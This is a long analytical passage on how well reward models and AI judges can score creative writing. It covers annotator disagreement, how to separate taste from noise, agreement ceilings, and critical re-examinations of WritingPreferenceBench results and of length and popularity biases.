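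Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's made the reward model less confident overall, but didn't teach it which pairs divide people. Its average confidence fell to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed and 66% on pairs where they didn't. The Bradley-Terry formula can recover a six-to-four split from all ten votes on a pair, but a reward model has to predict the split on new pairs from the text alone.

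On HelpSteer2, the reward model trained on the majority's choices was slightly less confident when annotators disagreed (72%) than when they agreed (75%). Similarly, an AI judge named a winner in 57% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with disagreement and 65% of those with agreement. On MultiPref, the judge's rates were nearly the same, at 74% and 73%.

These results support the claim that a single score hides disagreement, but they don't show that such a score favors work that offends few people. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response in pairs people disagreed about, which is closer to the majority's favorite beating the minority's.

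### Predicting the spread as well as the average

Zhang and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict two numbers for each response, an average reward $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. For two responses A and B, the difference between the rewards that annotators give them then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

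The last term accounts for annotators judging similar responses alike, and $\rho$ is larger when more annotators call the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the reward model's predictions so that the area under each part of the curve matches the share of annotators who gave that answer.

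Suppose the average difference is 0.4 in A's favor. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 63% of annotators should call the pair a tie and nearly all the rest should slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, about 29% should strongly prefer A and 17% should strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of 0.4 in both cases, although people are nearly indifferent in the first and sharply divided in the second.

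This made reward models somewhat better at spotting contested pairs, though they still missed many. Their AUC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary reward models all scored slightly below 0.5, the level of guessing. Accuracy in predicting annotators' choices stayed about the same. A related model that predicted the distribution of ratings from one to five reached an AUC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

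Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove contested pairs from training or treat them differently. For creative work, removing them would discard the differences in taste that people who hold this view want to preserve. A large spread also doesn't show who prefers which story, and it could come from careless votes as well as taste. Other pluralistic reward models, which represent several people's or groups' judgements instead of one average, are designed to keep more of this information.

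### DesignPref: learning one designer's taste

If disagreement is taste, a person's past choices should help to predict their future ones. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) tested this with 20 professional designers, who each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile app screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62% of the time, and alpha was 0.25. They agreed most about forms, at 72%, and least about screens such as login pages and media players, at 54% to 57%. This fits the claim that agreement is higher when a design has a clear function.

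Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Their 1,378 explanations point to recurring differences in taste. Some designers wanted sparse screens and others wanted more information in view. Some found light themes trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked more premium. They also disagreed about decorative images and whether a screen should emphasize one main action or offer many features. However, the designers could see their earlier choices when they wrote the explanations, and people can often find a reason for a choice they made hastily.

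Testing prediction avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices, and one pooled scorer on all 20 designers' 7,200 choices. On new screens, the personal scorers matched their designer's choices 60.2% of the time, and the pooled scorer 57.5%. If the designers had differed only through carelessness, the pooled scorer should have done at least as well, since it had 20 times the data. This is some evidence that their tastes were stable.

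But the advantage is small, and it depended on recording how strongly designers preferred each screen. Personal scorers trained only on which screen the designer preferred reached 57.2%. GPT-5 matched 57.7% of choices without examples, and giving it examples from the same designer raised this to only 58.9%.

The pooled scorer may also capture shared taste poorly. Two designers picked at random would agree about 62% of the time, which is more often than either kind of scorer matched a designer's choice. A better pooled scorer might therefore learn more of what designers share and close the gap. *DesignPref* shows that personal data can help, but it doesn't show that a single score has reached its limit.

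### When disagreement is only noise

People who believe in a shared standard can reply that some disagreement comes from the way researchers collect judgements. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) accept that disagreement is informative when a task draws on personal experience and belief. But they argue that tired or inattentive annotators and unclear guidelines add noise even to these tasks, so researchers shouldn't treat every disagreement as meaningful.

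Fatigue may have affected the judgements in *DesignPref*. The designers took about 90 minutes to judge 600 pairs, or about nine seconds per pair. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that personal uncertainty may have contributed to the disagreement and that designers sometimes changed their answers while deciding.

Vague instructions can have a similar effect. In the Human Creativity Benchmark's pairwise task, evaluators had no rubric and chose whichever output they preferred. One might have picked the advert that would serve a client better and another the more striking image, even if they agreed on how useful and how striking each one was. A clearer question can remove some apparent differences in taste, as the instruction to discount technical execution did in *A CAT with caveats*.

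But stricter instructions can produce agreement that means very little. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which the researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. A detailed rubric for creativity could fail in the same way, with judges agreeing only because they apply the same rules.

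Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to check whether the annotators represent the people whose judgements the model should predict. If a developer wants to predict which bedtime stories parents will like, the votes of horror fans without children are mostly noise, even if they are sincere and consistent. For a general writing assistant, those votes would reflect a taste worth keeping.

Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies in which researchers look for the source of each disagreement. These precautions can reduce noise, but they can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is taste. To measure that, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same works again, which neither Hopkins and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report doing.

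## How much of the disagreement is taste, and how accurate any single score could be

If two of the six readers who chose story A and two of the four who chose story B switched their votes next month, the split would still be six to four. One round of votes therefore can't show how much of the disagreement is lasting preference and how much is wavering.

### Separating taste from noise

Psychologists deal with this problem by treating a rating as a sum of parts. For one rater and one work,

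$$\text{rating} = q + t + e$$

where $q$ is how good raters in general find the work, $t$ is how much more or less this rater likes it than they do, and $e$ is noise, which would change if the same rater judged the work again. The three parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the ratings is the sum of their variances. Call their shares of the total $S$ for shared taste, $P$ for personal taste and $N$ for noise, so that $S + P + N = 1$.

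Some raters also give higher marks to everything, which may mean that they like everything more or only that they use the scale differently. This difference cancels out when the same rater compares two works, so it matters little for a reward model trained on pairs.

Now suppose most people give a story 3 out of 5 and one reader gives it 5. She may love this kind of story, or she may have been in a good mood. Asking more people won't settle which, because each of them adds a taste and a mood of their own. Asking her again will help, because her taste should carry over to the second rating and her mood probably won't. The shares follow from two correlations:

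$$\text{two different raters: } S \qquad\qquad \text{the same rater twice: } S + P$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives personal taste, and whatever the second leaves short of 1 is noise.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports a study in which people rated photographs of faces twice. Their gender ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all the stable variation was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which implies that about 40% of the stable variation was personal.

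The method can count noise as taste if raters remember their first answer and repeat it, and it counts a real change of taste between sessions as noise. Personal taste here also includes any other stable difference between raters, such as different ideas of what "creative" means.

### How both sides can cite the same ratings

Suppose shared taste makes up 25% of the variance in ratings of some stories. Two raters then correlate at 0.25. The reliability formula introduced earlier, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the average of ten raters a reliability of

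$$\frac{10 \times 0.25}{1 + 9 \times 0.25} = 0.77$$

A second panel of ten would therefore produce a fairly similar ranking, and the 0.77 is some evidence that people share standards.

If a reward model learned the shared part perfectly, its scores would correlate at $\sqrt{0.77}$, or 0.88, with the average of the ten raters, but at only $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.5, with any one rater's scores. It would explain just a quarter of the variation in what one person likes. Someone who thinks a single score erases taste can fairly cite this figure, although the 0.88 correlation comes from the same model, stories and readers.

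Neither figure shows what the other 75% consists of. It could be nearly all noise or mostly taste:

| | Mostly noise | Mostly taste |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 25% | 25% |
| Personal taste | 5% | 50% |
| Noise | 70% | 25% |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reliability of ten raters' average | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Correlation between one rater's two ratings | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Best single score against one rater | 0.50 | 0.50 |
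| Best personal score against one rater | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The best possible single score does equally well in both columns, so a developer can work out its limit from agreement between raters alone. The developer needs the second round of ratings to find out whether a model of individual taste could do better. Such a model would do almost no better than the single score in the left-hand column.

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that researchers on facial attractiveness had misread their own reliability figures. Most had reported that average ratings of faces were highly reliable and concluded that people largely agree about who is attractive. But the average ratings of 80 judges would have a reliability of 0.90 even if the judges' individual ratings correlated at only 0.10. Low agreement between individuals doesn't prove that their tastes differ either, because each judge may also be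 inconsistent. If two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each judge's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with their own earlier ones, then everything stable in their judgements is shared.

The same contrast appears in real data. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, participants rated the beauty of a large set of images. The average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while an individual's ratings correlated with other participants' at about 0.40 on average.

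### What happens when people rate the same things twice

Hönekopp ran three experiments, each with different faces and judges. The judges rated photographs of the faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a new order. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) followed the same procedure with 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces. Its participants were 95 young women, mostly psychology students, and about half of them rated the pictures by their own taste. The table covers that half and all three of Hönekopp's experiments. Each row adds up to less than 100%, and the rest comes mainly from raters who were generous or harsh throughout.

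| What people rated | Shared taste | Personal taste | Noise | Taste as a share of taste plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 31 white judges (Hönekopp) | 34% | 33% | 18% | 64% |
| Faces, ethnically mixed faces and judges (Hönekopp) | 26% | 33% | 22% | 60% |
| Faces, 100 students (Hönekopp) | 33% | 26% | 19% | 57% |
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 45% | 26% | 18% | 59% |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 16% | 47% | 23% | 67% |

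The last column, calculated from the others, is the closest estimate of how much of the disagreement is taste, at around 60% for faces and two-thirds for paintings. Faces and paintings differ more in how much taste people share. Two people's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, although the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92. A perfect model of shared taste would therefore correlate at about 0.45 with one viewer's ratings, while a perfect model of that viewer's own taste would reach about 0.84.

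Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate how much people in general would like each picture. For faces, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64, and these women disagreed with each other nearly as much as the first group had. A developer who tells annotators to judge for the average reader may therefore just collect their different ideas of what that reader likes.

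Paintings are not unusual among things people make. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared preferences for five kinds of image. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated from the public data how well each person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's:

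| Images | Correlation with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Carelessness probably doesn't explain this pattern. In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge landscapes and buildings. The participants agreed with each other more about the landscapes, although their ratings were equally reliable for both. The researchers suggest that faces and landscapes matter to nearly everyone in similar ways, whereas people bring different experiences to buildings and art. If that is right, stories should fall towards the lower end of the table.

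However, noise can cause as much disagreement as taste even when the personal share is large. In two sessions, Bruder and colleagues had 62 people rate recordings of 22 trained singers singing and speaking in five styles. Depending on the style, 59% to 75% of the stable variation in ratings was personal. But people's two ratings of the same recording correlated at only 0.49 on average, so about half of the variation was noise. Noise therefore probably caused at least as much disagreement as taste did. Even a perfect model of one listener would correlate at only about 0.7 with that listener's next ratings.

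All of these studies asked about liking, beauty or attractiveness rather than creativity, and none used stories. In the face and painting experiments, people saw each picture for a few seconds. A story takes longer to read and gives readers more to disagree about, but also more chance to lose concentration. The results make it unlikely that disagreement about stories is all noise, but we can't assume two-thirds of it is taste.

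### Experts and novices

Comparing the average ratings of large groups can also reveal differences in taste, without a second round of ratings. If experts and novices apply the same standard, their averages should match closely once each group is large enough for the noise to cancel out.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had ten published poets and 106 college students rate the creativity of 205 science fiction haiku, which other students had written in ten minutes. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, used the same design for very short stories, with ten published writers as the experts. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, presented both sets of results together. The last three rows below are calculated from their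 figures.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of ten experts' average | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of ten novices' average | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reliability of the full novice panel's average | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between expert and novice averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Correlation expected if both groups had one standard | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.33 | 0.53 |
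| Correlation between two novices | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The poem results are hard to explain as noise. The poets' and students' average ratings were reliable enough that they would have correlated at about 0.88 if both groups had been looking for the same thing, but they correlated at 0.22. The students had a shared standard, but it was very different from the poets'. For stories, the two standards overlapped much more. Kaufman, Baer and Cole had thought this might happen, because most students know fiction better than poetry.

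A reward model trained on a large crowd's votes could therefore predict other crowds' votes very well and still be a poor guide to what poets find creative. In such a case, Kaufman and Baer think the experts' judgement should take priority, because they regard the collective opinion of a field's experts as the most valid judgement of creativity available at the time. But a developer who wants a writing assistant to please students has no obvious reason to agree.

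Students agreed with each other much less than experts did. Because nobody rated the same work twice, we can't tell how much of this is varied taste and how much is students rushing through 200 pieces for course credit. Either way, how accurate a single score can be depends heavily on whose judgements it has to match. Based on the story figures, a perfect model of the experts' shared taste would correlate at about 0.73 with one expert's ratings, compared with only 0.32 for a perfect model of the students' shared taste and one student's ratings.

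Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which three composers didn't agree with each other, but music theorists and three kinds of teacher did. Groups of second and seventh graders also agreed with each other, but their ratings were unrelated to the adults'.

There is some evidence that outsiders can learn the experts' standard. Kaufman, Baer and Cole describe an experiment in which five people with backgrounds in psychology did a short training exercise and then rated 20 drawings. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with those of five artists. This is mildly encouraging, because a reward model also has to learn a panel's standard from examples. But the experiment used only 20 drawings and had no untrained group for comparison.

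### Agreement about human and AI stories

Expert writers also disagree about stories by professionals and AI models. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten creative writers assess 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of craft and originality. Stories by the language models of the time passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports that the experts' agreement on narrative structure and realism had a kappa between 0.27 and 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

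Many of the judgements should have been easy because the human and AI stories differed so much in quality. Experts would probably have agreed even less about 48 stories of similar quality, and that comparison matters more now that AI models write better.

Literary experts can agree on how a story works, even if they disagree on how good it is. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* also lists a study in which experts classified unreliable narrators in 817 texts, with a kappa above 0.7. Experts outside the arts also disagree about merit. Across 48 studies of peer review, the average kappa between reviewers of the same manuscript was 0.17.

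More recent work on stories has found similar levels of agreement. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which trains AI models to rewrite stories after a change to the plot, three annotators judged 200 texts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reliability of the three annotators' average ranged from 0.36, for whether events followed logically, to 0.67, for whether they were rational. The paper compares this with a 2022 study in which three raters' averages had a mean reliability of 0.40 over six criteria, with the lowest, 0.28, for surprise, the criterion closest to creativity.

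These figures describe averages of three people's ratings, so individuals agreed less. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives 0.16 to 0.40 for a pair of annotators in the newer study, and about 0.11 for surprise in the older one. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which attributes conflicting verdicts on AI writing partly to differences between readers, notes that the 2022 raters were crowd workers, not literary experts. Some of their disagreement may therefore be noise.

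### The ceiling for pairs

Reward models are usually tested on pairs, where the limit is easy to derive. If a share $p$ of readers prefers story A, a scorer that picks A matches a randomly chosen reader with probability $p$, and one that picks B does so with probability $1 - p$. The most accurate answer possible is therefore right

$$\max(p,\ 1 - p)$$

of the time. For the six-to-four split, that is 60%. The agreement ceiling of a whole test set is the average of this figure over its pairs. Take a set of 100 pairs:

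| How readers split | Number of pairs | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 40 | 55% |
| 70 to 30 | 30 | 70% |
| 90 to 10 | 30 | 90% |
| All pairs | 100 | 70% |

A scorer that matches 68% of individual choices on this set is almost as accurate as any single score can be, though 68% would be mediocre if 100% were possible.

The ceiling is closely related to the variance shares. If quality, taste and noise all follow bell curves, the best single score matches one reader's choice between two randomly chosen works with probability

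$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{S}}{\pi}$$

When $S$ is 25%, this comes to exactly two-thirds. For a model that also knows the reader's taste perfectly, $S + P$ replaces $S$. In the earlier example, that model's accuracy would be 68% if the rest of the variation is mostly noise and 83% if it is mostly taste. Personalisation would therefore add about two percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second.

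Researchers don't need to know the exact split on every pair to estimate the ceiling. If two randomly chosen readers make the same choice in a share $a$ of cases, the ceiling must lie between $a$ and

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The highest accuracy a single score could reach depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. For the designers in *DesignPref*, who agreed 62% of the time, that limit is 62% if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and about 74% if all pairs are equally contested. The accuracy of both the pooled and the personal scorers fell below this range.

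A scorer can achieve higher accuracy when the test labels are majority votes rather than individual judgements, because individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose 60% of all readers prefer A. A scorer that picks A will match a single reader 60% of the time, the majority of five readers 68% of the time and the majority of 101 readers about 98% of the time. A scorer tested against Reddit upvotes can therefore reach accuracies that would be impossible against individual readers.

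### What happens when a benchmark leaves out close pairs

The choice of works also affects how much people seem to agree. Hönekopp reanalyzed his three experiments by separating the faces with middling average ratings from those with the highest and lowest. Personal taste made up 84% of the stable variation among the middling faces, but only 35% among the extremes. The percentage fell because the shared part of the variation rose from 0.13 to 1.26 on the scale he used, while the amount of personal taste barely changed (0.64 and 0.68).

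Removing close pairs from a benchmark also raises its ceiling. Without the 40 pairs that split readers 55 to 45, the ceiling of the test set above rises from 70% to 80%, even though the readers and the remaining stories are the same.

Suppose a scorer picks the majority's favorite in every lopsided pair but can only guess on the close ones. It scores 80% on the filtered set, the highest score possible, so developers can't tell from that benchmark that it is useless on contested work. Even on the full set, it scores 68% against a ceiling of 70%. A developer would need many votes on each close pair to notice the problem.

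Filtering by agreement is an established practice. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers take disagreement as a sign that an item is hard and leave it out of the training or test data. They note that this assumes each item has one correct label, which disagreement obscures. Among creative benchmarks, LitBench and *StoryAlign* left out some close or uncertain cases.

Other kinds of filter can lower the highest accuracy a single score could reach. *Beyond Correctness*, the paper that introduced WritingPreferenceBench, matches texts in a way that removes differences most readers would agree about, which on its own leaves more room for taste. An accuracy of 65% on pairs like these could be more impressive than 80% on pairs with an obvious winner, so the percentages mean little unless the researchers also report how much people agreed.

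A filter based on a few votes also doesn't reliably remove contested pairs. If readers split 60 to 40, three annotators will still agree unanimously 28% of the time by chance, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they will choose the story that most readers like less. The pair then enters the benchmark as a clear case with the wrong label. Researchers can limit this by collecting more votes per pair. Publishing all the votes would also let others check a scorer's accuracy separately on close and lopsided pairs.

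## Whether reward models learn creative quality or things that accompany it

A reward model can come close to the agreement ceiling without learning what makes a story creative. Suppose readers prefer stories with richer characters, and those stories also tend to be longer. A scorer that only counts words will match many of the readers' choices. But it can't rank two stories of the same length, and a writer can raise a dull story's score by padding it.

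Researchers can test whether a reward model has learned creative quality by removing the differences that accompany quality and checking whether the model still matches human choices. *Beyond Correctness* tried this for writing and concluded that most reward models do little better than chance once those differences are removed.

### How WritingPreferenceBench works

The benchmark, by ByteDance Seed and the open-source research community M-A-P, contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors drafted short briefs in 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty AI models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

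Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest after eight hours of training. They gave a 3 to creative work fit for publication, a 2 to competent but predictable work, a 1 to formulaic work and a 0 to fundamentally flawed or off-topic work. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't very different.

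The two-out-of-three rule can only exclude pairs where at least one annotator reported a tie, because if all three have a preference, at least two must agree. The one-point gap probably did most of the filtering.

On average, four scalar reward models matched the annotators on 52.7% of pairs, and 14 AI judges matched them on 53.9%. The best generative reward model reached 81.8%. The table shows all seven reward models and three of the AI judges.

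| Scorer | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
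| Doubao-1.5-Pro | AI judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | AI judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

At least one scalar model did better than chance, although *Beyond Correctness* describes the scalar models' results as statistically indistinguishable from it. RM-Mistral scored 62.6%, far above the 50% expected from guessing, since the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,200 pairs. OpenAI o3's 42.0% in Chinese is about four standard errors below 50%. A score that low suggests that o3 consistently favoured texts the annotators rated lower, rather than that it couldn't tell the texts apart.

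### Is the 81.8% real?

The 81.8% comes from one model in one language. The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, much like the better scalar models. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table. The text gives 64.5% as the best generative score in Chinese, but the table lists 73.3%. Elsewhere, the text gives the top reward model's score across both languages as only 62.5%.

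RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 85.9% in English scriptwriting, one of the genre scores behind the 81.8%, is also odd. Nearly every other score in that genre is a multiple of 1/23, which implies 23 pairs, but 19 correct answers would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%. The 85.9% could be an average over several runs or a mistake.

The best reason for doubt is a second, much lower measurement. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% accuracy for the same model on what appear to be the same English pairs. For RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, it reports 57.4%, close to the original 56.8%. Chance can't explain a 22-point difference on 1,200 pairs. The order of the two texts probably can't either, since Xu and colleagues found that reversing it changed this model's accuracy by less than five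 points on average across six other tests. The prompts may have differed, or one of the two papers may contain an error.

If 59.8% is closer to the correct figure, the best generative model in English scores 62.5% and the best scalar model 62.6%, so the large advantage for written reasoning would disappear.

### Copied scores and small genres

The scalar models' results seem likely to contain another error. AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma, a much larger general one, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and score 48.0% and 49.0% in the eighth. Their averages and standard deviations are also identical. Someone probably copied one row over the other. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the scalar average only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.5%.

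The researchers also emphasize how widely accuracy varies between genres. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But Chinese poetry probably has only 11 pairs, because 20 of its 21 scores are multiples of one eleventh. The paper reports a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, which can't be right for Chinese, because 51 categories would need at least 1,020 pairs and there are only 600.

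For a scorer that guesses, the standard error on 11 pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{11}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points. A coin would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about once in every 15 attempts. With 21 scorers, eight genres and two languages, the paper reports 336 genre scores, so some extreme values were bound to appear. AceMath's 18.2% is two correct answers out of 11 and says very little about how it handles poetry.

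Chance doesn't explain everything, though. In English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 AI judges scored below 50%, and four of them got five or fewer of the 23 pairs right. A judge guessing at random would score that low about once in 200 attempts. The judges probably shared a preference that the annotators didn't have, but 23 pairs are too few to identify it.

### Are the texts really matched?

The English winners average 1,450 words and the losers 840. A few very long winners account for much of this gap, but the median winner, at 962 words, is still about a fifth longer than the median loser, at 792. Chinese winners are longer too. A rule that always picked the longer text might therefore beat some of the reward models, and the benchmark would be more informative if the researchers had published that rule's score.

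Some losing texts also have plain faults. Under the detailed guidelines, annotators could give a 1 to a text that was in the wrong language, had awkward wording or had a subheading on every paragraph. The median score for losing texts in Chinese was 1. Of the 51 categories, 20 are functional or promotional documents, such as meeting minutes, product manuals and slogans, for which creativity is only part of what makes a text good.

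These flaws should have made the benchmark easier, because a scorer could often find the winner without judging creativity. Surprisingly, many scorers still stayed near 50%. However, the English labels come from only four people, so some of the missed pairs may reflect their personal tastes.

### The same pairs with newer judges

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, reused 263 of the pairs to test eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, showing each pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, no better than the best judges in the original study, although more capable models have appeared since. A rubric helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.2%.

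The order of the texts had a large effect on some judges. Kimi K2.6 reversed its verdict on 11% of pairs when the order changed, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 79%. A reversed pair counts as half correct because one of the two verdicts is right, which pulls the overall score towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an accuracy of 58.4% but reversed its verdict on 62% of pairs, so it must have matched the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict was stable. There were only around 100 such pairs, but the result suggests that a judge with a low score can have some real ability that is masked by a bias towards one position.

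### Why reasoning seems to help in one benchmark and hurt in another

In LitBench, a generative reward model became less accurate when Fein and colleagues trained it to reason before its verdict. *Beyond Correctness* instead suggests that reasoning may be necessary for judging subjective quality. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
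| Raters | Reddit users who upvoted stories | 11 trained annotators |
| Rubric | None | A four-point scale with criteria for each genre |
| Texts | Stories by people | AI responses, from fantasy stories to meeting minutes |
| How the model learned to reason | By imitating GPT-4.1's explanations of LitBench pairs | By reinforcement learning on other preference data |
| What the researchers compared | Similar models trained on the same pairs, with and without reasoning | Models from different developers with different training |

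The rubric is a plausible explanation. When annotators follow written criteria, a model may be able to reconstruct their choices by writing out its own criteria. Reddit users had no such criteria and may have upvoted a story because it made them laugh. Having to justify its choice might then lead a model to pick the story that is easier to defend.

But there is little evidence that the scorers did poorly because they lacked criteria. A rubric helped only one of Chen and colleagues' eight judges. Xu and colleagues trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it, and the pair reached 63.2% on the English pairs. That was the best result in their comparison, but only slightly above RM-Mistral, which scores responses without writing anything first. RRM-7B, which also reasons before judging, scored 44.7%.

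The last row of the table matters most because LitBench varied the reasoning while keeping the training pairs the same, whereas WritingPreferenceBench compared models that differ in many other ways. Even within *Beyond Correctness*, AI judges with built-in reasoning did no better than those without. Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. Without a rubric, it matched the annotators 63.9% of the time with reasoning and 61.6% without. The difference is six pairs out of 263, well within the range of chance.

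Other writing tests also give mixed results. On a private writing test in *Open Rubric System* (2026), two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 models scored 84.3% and 77.9%, and a scalar model a quarter of their size scored 79.1%. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how reward models handle varied preferences, found that generative reward models did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks, while scalar ones did not. It suggests that long texts distract generative models with surface variation. But Chen and colleagues found no general fall in accuracy as the texts in their WritingPreferenceBench sample got longer.

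Training can also teach a model to give reasons that have little to do with its verdict. Li and colleagues point out that a wrong derivation in mathematics rarely ends in the right answer, but a bad critique of two stories still has an even chance of ending with the right choice. A model might praise story A for vivid dialogue that isn't there, pick A and earn the full reward. Over thousands of pairs, training can reinforce unreliable critiques along with correct choices. A fluent explanation of why A is more creative is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to recognize creativity.

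### Length and popularity

Length is a common substitute for creative quality and the easiest to detect, because it can be counted. A reward model learned to rely on it from Reddit votes when Fein and colleagues did not balance text lengths. AI judges can make a similar mistake without training on votes. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer to a chemistry question that covered many related topics but spent only a few sentences on the problem itself. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while a human expert gave it 5.87.

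Popularity is harder to separate from quality. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where over 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw no download counts. The others were randomly divided into eight "worlds" and saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

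Because every world started with the same songs and no downloads, differences between their final rankings had to come from chance and from people following one another. When people could see the download counts, the hits were bigger and harder to predict. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

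Upvotes on Reddit work similarly, since a story that gets a few early votes becomes more visible and attracts more votes. LitBench requires the winning story to be the later one, which removes the advantage of having been online longer but not the advantage of a lucky start.

A reward model is given only a story's text, so it could not predict upvotes on new stories if they were mostly luck. Accuracy well above chance therefore means that something in the text affects upvotes. The greater danger is that the model learns what wins the first few votes, such as a joke in the opening line, and underrates stories that improve slowly. Researchers could test this by asking people to read the same stories in full, without seeing any votes, and comparing their choices with the upvotes.

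### Familiarity

A creative work has to be new, so a preference for the familiar is an especially harmful substitute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate AI answers tend to favor typical text, meaning text that a language model would consider likely. They write the reward that raters' choices imply as

$$r = q + \alpha \log p + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the text's true quality, $p$ is the probability that a language model trained only to predict text would give it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward typical text over and above its quality.

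Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a story has two equally good endings, one ten times as likely as the other. The more likely ending's score is higher by $0.5 \times \log 10$, or 1.15, so it would win 76% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to give the more surprising ending a lower score.

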